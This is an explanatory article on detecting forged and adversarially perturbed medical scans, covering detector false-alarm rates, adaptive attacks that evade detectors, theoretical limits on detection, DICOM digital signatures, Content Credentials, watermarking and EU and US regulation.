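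Screening only the scans that are more likely to be fake can increase the share of flags that are correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are more common, and reporting the share of correct interventions for a range of plausible attack rates. Suppose an insurer screens only the 5,000 most expensive claims, and these contain 80 of the 100 fakes. The detector would flag 75 fakes and about 236 genuine scans, so 24% of its flags would be correct instead of 1.9%.

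### What should happen to a flagged scan

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a detector's score can justify a closer review of an item but still be far too weak to support a public accusation. When at most two flags in 100 are correct, nobody should refuse a claim, delay treatment or write "suspected forgery" in a patient's file because of a flag alone.

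The review should look for evidence outside the image. A hospital can check whether the scanner's log lists the examination, and an insurer can ask the clinic for the original file. Running the same detector again adds nothing, and a second detector adds less than it seems to if it relies on the same traces. Reviewers should also record their findings, because confirmed false alarms show whether the threshold still fits.

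Passing the detector does not prove a scan's origin either. Shahriyar and colleagues therefore tested a registry that separately records each image's technical quality, the detector's verdict, and whether an independent record supports the claim that the image shows a real examination. This last entry can be verified, unsupported or unknown. The registry also records the submitter's intended use, since a generated X-ray is harmless when openly supplied as training data.

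The researchers tested the registry on eight X-rays, keeping the pixels the same and changing only the stated purpose and the supporting record. Using the records alone, the registry rejected every image presented as a real examination without support and accepted the images declared as synthetic. When the researchers added the quality check and the detector, it accepted only two of the four verified genuine examinations, down from all four. Eight images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the example shows that genuine examinations can be rejected if a detector can overrule a trustworthy record.

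## Testing the detector against an attacker who plans for it

Almost all the fakes in the tests above came from people who weren't trying to get past a detector. The closest exception is the simulated forger in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, who knew nothing about the detector but submitted the best-looking fakes, and got no more of them past both checks. An adaptive attacker knows that a detector is in place and plans for it.

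A detector is also a classifier with a score and a threshold, so it has no special protection against an attacker who plans for it. The gradient attacks that push a diagnostic score towards "no disease" can also push a detector's score towards "genuine". An attacker who perturbs a real scan has to fool both the diagnostic classifier and the detector with the same small change. A forger who has added a tumour only has to fool the detector, since the classifier already reports the tumour.

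Most of the medical research on this question concerns perturbed scans, and the first results favoured the defender.

### Easy to attack, easy to detect

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (preprint 2019, journal article 2021), Ma, Niu and colleagues attacked classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, with access to the classifiers' weights. Each of three multi-step attacks cut the accuracy of all three classifiers below 1% while changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255.

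They concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, where attacks often need changes of more than eight levels. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the figure for photographs comes from another study in which the attacker had to make the classifier give one chosen wrong answer, while the medical attacks only had to flip a two-way answer.

Ma and colleagues mainly blame the size of the networks. Developers use networks designed for large collections of everyday objects for much simpler medical tasks. The classifier's loss then rises very steeply around each scan, so a tiny change to the scan can greatly increase the classifier's error.

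The researchers also trained detectors on the classifiers' internal features. One simple detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 against every attack on every task. Another, which measured how densely genuine scans of the same class cluster around the scan being tested, reached at least 0.99. On everyday photographs, such detectors often have AUCs below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. A detector trained only on one-step FGSM attacks also recognised the other three types perfectly.

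They explain that an attack on a scan moves the network's attention from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, whereas an attack on a photograph of a cat moves it from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. Genuine scans produce rather simple features, so attacked scans stand out.

All four attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, so the AUCs measure how well the detector works against an attacker who doesn't know or doesn't care about it.

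### Hiding among normal features

*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) explains why the attacked scans stood out. In a network with two possible answers, each step of the attack pushes every internal feature in a direction that depends only on the weights of its final layer. These weights don't change between steps, so the steps add up and carry the features far beyond the range found in genuine scans.

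The researchers then measured how far the features could move. With changes of at most one grey level per pixel, the average activation in one deep layer of a retinal classifier rose from 0.375 to 2.048. In the same test on small everyday photographs, the average activation rose by only 0.074.

Because the features move so easily, an attacker can also move them back. The researchers gave the attack a second aim of keeping the features in every layer close to those of genuine scans with the diagnosis the attacker wants. They measured closeness with the squared distance that a Mahalanobis detector uses, so the attack directly reduces the quantity the detector checks.

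These are the detectors' AUCs against one multi-step attack, with and without the second aim:

| What the detector uses | Eye: plain attack | Eye: hidden attack | Chest: plain attack | Chest: hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of nearby genuine scans | 0.990 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 | 0.064 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Distances to the nearest neighbours | 0.998 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
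| Support vector machine trained on features | 0.995 | 0.286 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Neural network trained on features | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.318 |

The attack still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of the retinal photographs and 90.9% of the chest X-rays, without changing any pixel by more than one grey level. At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine scans, the neural-network detector had caught every attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but it caught only 12.8% of those that were on retinal photographs and 0.7% on X-rays.

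An AUC of 0 means that the detector rated every attacked X-ray as more typical than every genuine one, so a detector that also flagged overly typical scans would have caught them all. That wouldn't help for long, because an attacker can aim for features about as typical as those of genuine scans, as researchers had already done against a similar detector in 2017.

Yao and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights, and allowed changes of up to four grey levels. The AUC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 1.00 to 0.09 and that of the neural network from 1.00 to 0.44. In this setting, hiding from the detectors also reduced the share of scans that fooled the classifier, from 83.2% to 68.2%. A later version of the work, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), extends the attack to three-dimensional scans.

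### Ten detectors and three attackers

The same thing had already happened outside medicine. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They defined three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but doesn't have the detector or its exact training data.
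- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's weights.

Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of weak attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of genuine images.

The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten detectors. Those that add a second neural network were the least effective. One caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, and none when the attacker optimised against both networks at once. On average, the attacker had to change the image only slightly more than without the detector. Against a closely related design, a limited-knowledge attacker who trained a stand-in on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

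One supposed sign of an attack was specific to the test images, a collection of handwritten digits. Genuine images in that collection nearly always have a completely black border, and attacks left traces of grey there. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

The most effective detector ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first planned attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. Their second attack, designed to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded on 98%. On colour photographs, this took changes about five times as large, which were still invisible. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

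### Recent medical detectors

Searches of preprints and PubMed found no test from 2025 or 2026 of a medical fake detector against an attacker who plans for the detector. Two recent papers are similar enough that a buyer might mistake them for such a test.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to a scan and flags the scan if the classifier's score changes a lot. The noise should disrupt a carefully computed change but hardly affect a genuine scan. Across three network designs and three types of scan, the method caught 94.8% of attacks on average and falsely flagged 3.0% of genuine scans. The paper lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths.

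The experiments don't support that. They used four standard attacks, none of which took the noise check into account. The researchers also stopped each multi-step attack as soon as the classifier's answer changed, which leaves the scan just past the threshold, where a little noise can push it back. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner found that blurring undid 80% of the attacks that had barely succeeded but gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it. A noise check may do better than blurring, but nobody has shown that it does.

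*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for tumours added to or removed from brain MRI scans. Its training included FGSM and PGD attacks, which should help against those attacks. The paper reports 91.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. If both figures describe the same scores, they are barely consistent, because 91.5% accuracy on the paper's mix of genuine and altered scans implies an AUC of at least about 0.81.

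A 2026 review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, calls for adversarial robustness to become a basic part of evaluating such detectors.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting attacked images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Many developers turned to detection because it seemed easier.

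Suppose a diagnostic system can answer "attacked" instead of giving a diagnosis. It is robust at distance e on a scan if it diagnoses the untouched scan correctly and, for every version that differs by at most e, either gives the correct diagnosis or answers "attacked". Anyone who has such a system can build an ordinary classifier from it that is robust at distance e/2:

1. Run the system on the incoming scan, which an attacker may have changed by up to e/2. If it gives a diagnosis, use that.
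2. If it answers "attacked", search all images within e/2 of the incoming scan for one that the system accepts, and use its diagnosis.

The search always succeeds, because the patient's original scan is within e/2 of the input and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, and within that distance the system never gives a wrong diagnosis.

The resulting classifier is far too slow to use. If e is four grey levels, the search covers up to five values for each of 50,176 pixels, and the number of candidate images has about 35,000 digits. Tramèr's argument still applies, because nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by using more computing time on each image. If a detector's test results imply a classifier far more robust than any that exists, the detector is probably weaker than those results suggest.

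Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best real ones. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes up to a certain size. By the reduction, that implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, but the best real classifier managed 30%. Detectors with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the theory well. One had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255.

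The same check works on the noise method. The implied accuracy is at least 100% minus the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For PGD attacks on one of the chest X-ray classifiers, that is 100 − 2.9 − 0.7 − 6, or about 90%. The attacks changed pixels by up to 1% of the brightness range. If the method resisted every attack of that size, it would imply a classifier that stays right on about 90% of X-rays under any change up to half that size, or about 1.3 grey levels.

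For comparison, the best classifiers that Tramèr cites for everyday photographs reached 55% at one grey level on ImageNet and 85% at two on a simpler dataset. Telling pneumonia from normal is easier than either task, so 90% isn't impossible, but it would be a remarkable result from adding random noise.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, and it can't settle whether a particular claim is false. Applying it requires a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so it can't be used to check a paper that gives only an AUC. It also doesn't cover visible patches, because the proof adds two distances together and that step fails with the usual measure of a patch's size. For edited and wholly generated scans, the detector is already a classifier with two answers, "genuine" and "fabricated", and the theorem implies that adding a third, "attacked", would at most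 about double the size of change that the detector can withstand.

### A ceiling set by the images themselves

The second limit applies even if the attacker never alters the scan after generating it. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake images. TV is the largest value that any detection rule can achieve for the share of fakes it flags minus the share of genuine images it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of image are statistically identical and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

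By definition, a detector with false-alarm rate f can catch at most a share f + TV of the fakes. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, added this up over all false-alarm rates to get

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof was written for text, but it also applies to images, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) discusses it for generated images.

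| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 25% |

If the total variation distance between the distributions of real and fake scans is 0.2, a flag from any detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can multiply the odds that a scan is fake by at most five.

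Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fabricated scans, and test results give only a minimum. The whole-image DINOv3 detector caught 93.5% of SynthCheX fakes and flagged 4.8% of genuine NIH scans, so the TV between those two sets is probably at least about 0.89, though part of that may come from differences between the collections. A poor result doesn't show that TV is small. After JPEG compression at quality 75, that detector's recalibrated catch rate was only 42 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, but the gap was 87 points for a detector trained on processed images and tested on the same files.

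How real a fake looks is also a bad guide to whether it can be detected. If every fake contained a faint pattern that no scanner produces, the total variation distance (TV) between fake and genuine scans would be 1, even if no radiologist could see the pattern. The theorem therefore proves that detection must fail if generators come to match genuine scans statistically, but not that they will.

Making a detector robust can further lower its maximum possible AUC. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) considers a detector whose answer changes for at most a share α of images when random noise is added. Its AUC is at most A/(1 − α) + α, where A is its AUC on noisy versions of the same images. If α is 0.05 and A is 0.80, the limit is 0.89. Noise blurs the differences between genuine and fake images, so a detector whose answers rarely change under noise can't depend much on the faintest differences.

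Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit applies to one item at a time, and that TV rises quickly towards 1 with more items from the same source. Suppose a rule flags 60% of fakes and 40% of genuine scans, which makes it nearly useless for a single image. An insurer has 101 independent scans from one clinic, all genuine or all fake, and flags the clinic if the rule flags more than half of them. The insurer would catch about 98% of fraudulent clinics and wrongly flag about 2% of honest ones. This could work against a clinic that forges scans in bulk, but not against a claimant who sends one X-ray. A clinic that mixes a few fakes with many genuine scans would be much harder to catch.

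### What makes a real attack harder

As with diagnostic classifiers, a test that gives the attacker full access to the detector shows close to the worst case. It is uncertain how much it protects a detector if the attacker lacks that access. *RAID* (2025) describes 216,000 images of everyday scenes that researchers altered to fool seven detectors at once. The images also lowered the performance of every other detector the researchers tried. But *Deepfake Media Forensics*, a review, reports that attacks on conventional image networks usually don't work on detectors built on CLIP, and that attacks on CLIP-based detectors usually don't work on conventional networks. DSKI is built on CLIP, so it might resist an attack computed on a conventional network, but an attacker can prepare for both kinds.

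Attackers may not need gradients either. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) summarises earlier work that fooled detectors without any access to them, by changing what an image shows instead of adding noise.

Attackers can also get access to the published medical detectors more easily than it sounds. Anyone can download MedForge-Reasoner. DSKI and the DINOv3 detector both start from public networks, and the real scans used to train the DINOv3 detector are public too, so a determined attacker could build a close stand-in.

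Several checks help if they measure different things. When Yao and colleagues tried an older attack on retinal photographs that targets only the density detector, that detector's AUC fell to 0.52. The Mahalanobis detector still scored 0.87 and the neural network 0.95, so a hospital using all three would probably have noticed. Yao and colleagues' own attack weakened all the detectors at once because they relied on the same internal features. A forger may also have to satisfy a radiologist and keep the forged finding visible, and each requirement makes traces of the forgery harder to hide.

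Secrecy and query limits make trial-and-error attacks harder. An attack that needs 10,000 answers, like the one-pixel attack on diagnostic classifiers, would be impractical against an insurer that answers 20 claims a year from the same person. But query limits don't stop that person from submitting 20 different fakes. If a detector catches 93.5% of fakes and its misses are independent, at least one of the 20 will get through about 74% of the time. The insurer needs to investigate after the first well-supported flag, so that the forger doesn't get 20 attempts. Secrecy is also hard to maintain once a vendor has sold the same detector to hundreds of customers.

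### Reporting a result so that the attacker is plain

A detection rate means little unless the reader knows who was trying to avoid detection. The evaluator should give a separate result for each attacker, at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, and preferably the whole curve. This invented example is for 1,000 forged X-rays:

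| Attacker assumed | Access | Forgeries that passed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | None | 60 |
| Knows the type of detector | A stand-in trained on other data | 420 |
| Knows the type and can query it | The stand-in, plus 100 yes-or-no answers per scan | 610 |
| Has the detector | Weights and threshold | 970 |

A vendor that published only the first row could advertise 94% detection. A hospital worried about an intruder with a stolen copy of the detector needs the last row, while an insurer might reasonably base its plans on the second or third.

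The test report should state how much the attacker could change each pixel, how many attempts they had per scan, and whether a clinician confirmed that the forged finding was still visible. The evaluator has to set the threshold on genuine scans before the attack and not change it afterwards.

For perturbed scans, the most useful measure is the share of all attacked scans that both changed the diagnosis and passed the detector. A detection rate can depend on which attacks are counted. For one chest X-ray classifier, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's method caught about 99% of attacks when they discarded the failed ones, and 86.1% when they included all 624 test scans. A hospital needs the first measure rather than either of these rates, because a failed attack that goes unnoticed does no harm.

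A reader should suspect the test if the attacker with the weights does worse than the one unaware of the detector, because that means the planned attack is faulty. The attack is probably also faulty if it still fails when pixels can change by any amount. Publishing the detector's code lets others try a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner had to rewrite the code for seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers hadn't released it.

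## Checking where a scan came from

A real examination leaves evidence outside the image, such as a doctor's order, an appointment and an entry in the scanner's log. This evidence is called a provenance record. Gaps in such records exposed the Wuxi fraud, and better images would not have hidden them. A digital signature is a provenance record that software can check automatically.

### How a digital signature works

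Scanners and hospital archives exchange images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name, the time and the machine. Signing and checking a file takes four steps:

1. The scanner calculates a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on every bit of the data it covers. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different hash.
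2. The scanner combines the hash with its private key, a secret number. The result is the signature.
3. The scanner stores the signature in the header with a certificate, which contains the matching public key and the name of its owner.
4. The recipient's software calculates the hash again from the file it received. It uses the public key to recover the hash that the scanner signed, and compares the two.

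In RSA, the method that DICOM uses, the signature s of a hash h is

s = hᵈ mod n, and the check is h = sᵉ mod n

The private key is d, the public key is made up of e and n, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the hash is 5. The signature is 14, the remainder when 5⁷ = 78,125 is divided by 33. The recipient calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the hash, so the check succeeds.

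If someone then adds a tumour and the new hash is 6, the old signature still gives 5 and the check fails. The forger would need the signature 30, because 30³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by n. With numbers this small, the forger could find it by trial and error. In practice n has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find the right signature without the private key.

Unlike a detector, this check has no threshold to set, and it works equally well against every generator.

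### What DICOM provides

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. The scanner's own signature (DICOM, 2024) lets a recipient verify that the pixels have not changed since the scanner created the image, but manufacturers don't have to offer it. DICOM (2026) also describes a signature tied to a technician or physician, who logs in or uses a smart card. RSNA's press release recommends automatically attaching signatures linked to the technologist when the image is taken, and the standard already has most of the features this requires.

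The scanner's signature must cover at least the pixels, details of the equipment, and the identification numbers of the image and the study. It need not cover the patient's name and number, so someone could change them without invalidating the signature. A hospital can catch this by looking up the study number in its own records. Signatures would also have made the Wuxi fraud harder, because a copied ultrasound image would have had the same numbers in two patients' files unless someone changed them, which would have invalidated the signature.

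Few hospitals seem to use any of this. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, very few scanners can sign or encrypt images. The review says hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their equipment can't handle them, and manufacturers don't add them because few customers ask. Hospitals also have no accepted standard way to distribute and renew certificates across machines from different makers. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* described much the same obstacle in 2007. There seems to be no more recent count of hospitals that sign their scans.

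DICOM's cryptography is also old. DICOM (2026) still permits MD5, a hash method that its inventors advise against using. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes newer methods and notes that most certificate issuers no longer support the certificate format that DICOM specifies.

### Where signatures fail

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but it isn't evidence that its contents were true then. The employees' ultrasounds in the Texas fraud were real scans, so a scanner that signed its images would have given each one a valid signature.

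The signature also doesn't protect a scan from tampering before it is signed. The 2020 review describes a small computer that sits between a scanner and the archive and signs images from older machines. The CT-GAN researchers hid their own computer at almost the same point in a hospital's network. If an intruder's device sat between the scanner and the signing computer, the signing computer would sign the forged scans.

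Anyone who steals a scanner's private key can sign forgeries that appear to come from that scanner. Service or installation engineers typically install the keys, so people outside the hospital may have had access to them. A hospital that discovers a theft can cancel the certificate, but it still has to work out which earlier signatures to trust. Certified timestamps help because an independent service records that a hash existed on a given date. An image with a timestamp from before the theft can't be a forgery made with the stolen key. Timestamps also help when certificates expire, typically after a few years.

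Ordinary processing such as lossy compression, cropping or resizing also breaks signatures because it changes the pixels, and a failed check does not show whether the change was fraudulent. Zhang and colleagues note that even dividing compressed pixel data into different-sized pieces can invalidate a signature, although the image stays the same. A broken signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery by itself, but it is a reason to request the original file.

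Finally, a forger can delete the signature. If an archive contains both signed and unsigned scans, an unsigned forgery looks like any older image. The hospital can record when each scanner started signing and investigate every later scan that has no signature. For older scans, it can calculate hashes now and store them on a separate system. The hashes would reveal any later change to a scan, but they can't show that it was genuine to begin with.

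### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of an image's origin and editing history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, publishes the specification and describes the system as opt-in (C2PA, 2025). Unlike a scanner's signature, the record can list later edits, such as cropping or a change made with an AI tool.

The other advantage is a shared list of trusted signers. DICOM leaves each site to decide how to issue and distribute certificates, so an insurer that receives a signed scan may have no way to tell whether the key belongs to a hospital scanner or a forger's laptop. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that C2PA runs a certification programme and publishes a trust list. A similar list of hospital scanners would be very useful, but none seems to exist.

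Content Credentials share the main weakness of DICOM signatures. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature shows that the record is unchanged and was signed with a particular key, but not that its statements are true. An attacker can also replace an image's record with one that makes different statements. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) reports that the check skips some parts of the file, so changes there go unnoticed. This would matter for a scan if the skipped parts held the patient's details.

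Cropping may eventually be less of a problem. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes signatures that stay valid when someone crops an image, which would suit journal figures. It also points out that C2PA relies on a trustworthy image editor.

*Add Synthetic Data Flag* (O'Donnell, 2024) introduced a simpler label to DICOM, an optional field that marks an image as synthetic. O'Donnell wrote that the field isn't meant to stop fraud, because "bad actors would ignore this flag". He added that a synthetic scan's header may name a real scanner model and an X-ray tube voltage, even though no X-rays were used. A plausible header is therefore weak evidence that a scan is real, and Chiu and colleagues found that one line of record text can sway a vision-language model's verdict.

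### Invisible watermarks can harm the classifier

An invisible watermark hides information in the pixels that software can read but people can't see. It is harder to remove than a signature, and RSNA's press release recommends it for medical images. But a watermark changes the pixels, and small pixel changes can make a classifier fail.

Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, tested this on chest X-rays, brain MRI and lung CT. They trained three standard networks on unmarked images and then tested them on images with hidden messages of 100 to 1,000 bits. They also varied the strength of the mark. A stronger mark survives more processing but distorts the image more. These are the results for sorting X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19:

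| Watermark | Similarity to the original (SSIM) | MobileNetV2 accuracy | DenseNet201 accuracy | DenseNet169 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 96.8% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| 100 bits, strength 50 | 0.99 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 bits, strength 100 | 0.94 | 88.1% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| 1,000 bits, strength 300 | 0.79 | 78.7% | 82.1% | 80.3% |

The smallest, weakest mark had little effect on X-rays but lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on CT by 12.2%. The paper gives the largest accuracy loss as "over 50%" in its abstract but "up to 41%" in its conclusion, so the X-ray table is more reliable evidence.

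The table probably overstates the harm to a typical hospital. For each setting, the researchers tried 81 positions for the mark and reported the most damaging one. A hospital that chose a position without regard to the classifier would usually lose less accuracy. The researchers also didn't retrain the networks on marked images, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

The 2020 review warns that if one hospital marks its scans and another doesn't, a network retrained on both may learn to use the watermark instead of the disease. Some researchers have designed watermarks to make diagnostic models fail, to stop unauthorised analysis of patients' images. *Preventing Unauthorized AI Over-Analysis by Medical Image Adversarial Watermarking* (2023) describes one.

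A hospital could limit the damage by hiding only a short identifier in each scan. A hundred bits hold about 12 characters, while a typical RSA signature has 2,048 bits, more than the longest message tested. The hospital should still first compare its classifiers' results on marked and unmarked copies of the same scans. The recipient also needs a secret key to read the mark, and no standard exists for medical watermarks or for sharing such keys.

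### Watermarks on generated images

The company behind an image generator can also watermark every image it produces, which would let an insurer look for the mark without judging the anatomy. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 submitted scans are fake, 40 of the fakes still carry a readable mark, and the software wrongly finds a mark on one genuine scan in 10,000. The software would flag 40 fakes and about 10 genuine scans, so 80% of its flags would be right. With the same number of fakes, fewer than 2% of the DINOv3 detector's flags were right at a 5% false-alarm target.

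The check would miss the other 60 fakes. Anyone who runs an open-source generator on their own computer can leave the mark out, and a finding painted in by hand has no mark. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a scan is genuine. A mark isn't proof of fraud either, because a patient may have used an AI editor to remove her name from a genuine X-ray.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for manipulated inputs and for marking generated images. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Diagnostic classifiers sold as medical devices are generally high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale.

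The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty for medical devices to 2 August 2028. A model first sold before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if exempt until then. A hospital that wants protection against perturbed scans before then will have to ask for it in its purchase contract.

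Article 15 also applies more clearly to perturbed scans than to edited ones, because it is debatable whether a classifier that detects a forged tumour has made an error. A classifier that an insurer uses only to process claims may fall outside the high-risk rules.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing and systems built solely for scientific research, which may include some medical generators.

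The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content in June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies can follow it to help show that they comply, but under the Omnibus such codes create no legal presumption of compliance.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for security flaws and to design the devices with reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity guidance, issued in 2023 and updated in 2025, recommends authentication, encryption, event logs and checks on the integrity of incoming data. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can largely choose their own methods. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices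 includes altered inputs that cause misclassification in its list of threats to consider. None of these documents generally requires scans to be signed.

### Which records to demand

The best choice of records depends on who controls the scanner and who would gain from a fake.

| Setting | Records to demand | Main gap | Use for a pixel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital archive | Scanner signature, scanner log, doctor's order | Older scans without signatures | Scans from outside, and searches after a break-in |
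| Insurer | Original file sent directly by the clinic, with its study number and log entry | A dishonest clinic that controls its own scanner and keys | Choosing which claims to investigate |
| Research repository | Signed statement from the contributing hospital, with spot checks | Removing patients' identities breaks the scanner's signature | Old collections and suspicious batches |

A hospital is best placed to check where a scan came from because it owns the scanners. It can require signatures and encrypted transfer whenever it buys new equipment, and until then it can match each scan to an order and an entry in the scanner's log. If an intruder gets into the archive, comparing the archived scans with an offline backup is better than running a detector, especially for finding cancers that have been erased from CT scans, which the detectors described earlier have not been shown to catch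 reliably. A detector is more useful for scans that patients bring on a disc from a clinic the hospital can't reach.

An insurer should get the file from the clinic's archive instead of from the claimant, since a screenshot or JPEG has usually lost its digital signature and header. It can also ask clinics to register their scanners' public keys in advance, so that a forger can't pass off a scan signed with his own key.

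Checking where a scan came from does not stop a dishonest clinic from scanning the wrong person. The insurer then has to check whether the patient was there, whether the examination times are possible and whether the same image appears in other claims. A detector, or a search for the marks that generators now have to add, can help the insurer choose which expensive claims to check.

A research repository can't check a patient's identity, because hospitals remove names and normally replace the identification numbers before sharing scans. Before anonymising a scan, the hospital can verify its original signature. It can then sign the anonymised file itself and keep a private list linking each shared image to its examination. The repository can ask the hospital to confirm a random sample against that list. If the hospital confirms all of 299 randomly chosen images, the repository can be 95% confident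 that less than 1% of the collection is fabricated, provided the hospital answers honestly.

Repositories also copy data from one another, and verification details can be lost in the process. In a small test in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, import software that didn't check hashes marked records with missing verification details as trusted, while software that checked hashes left those records as "unknown".

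A detector is most useful to a repository when it checks old collections whose hospitals can no longer confirm where the scans came from. Genuine scans from a new source can cause most of the detector's alarms, so the repository should compare batches from the same source and ask the contributor about any batch that stands out.
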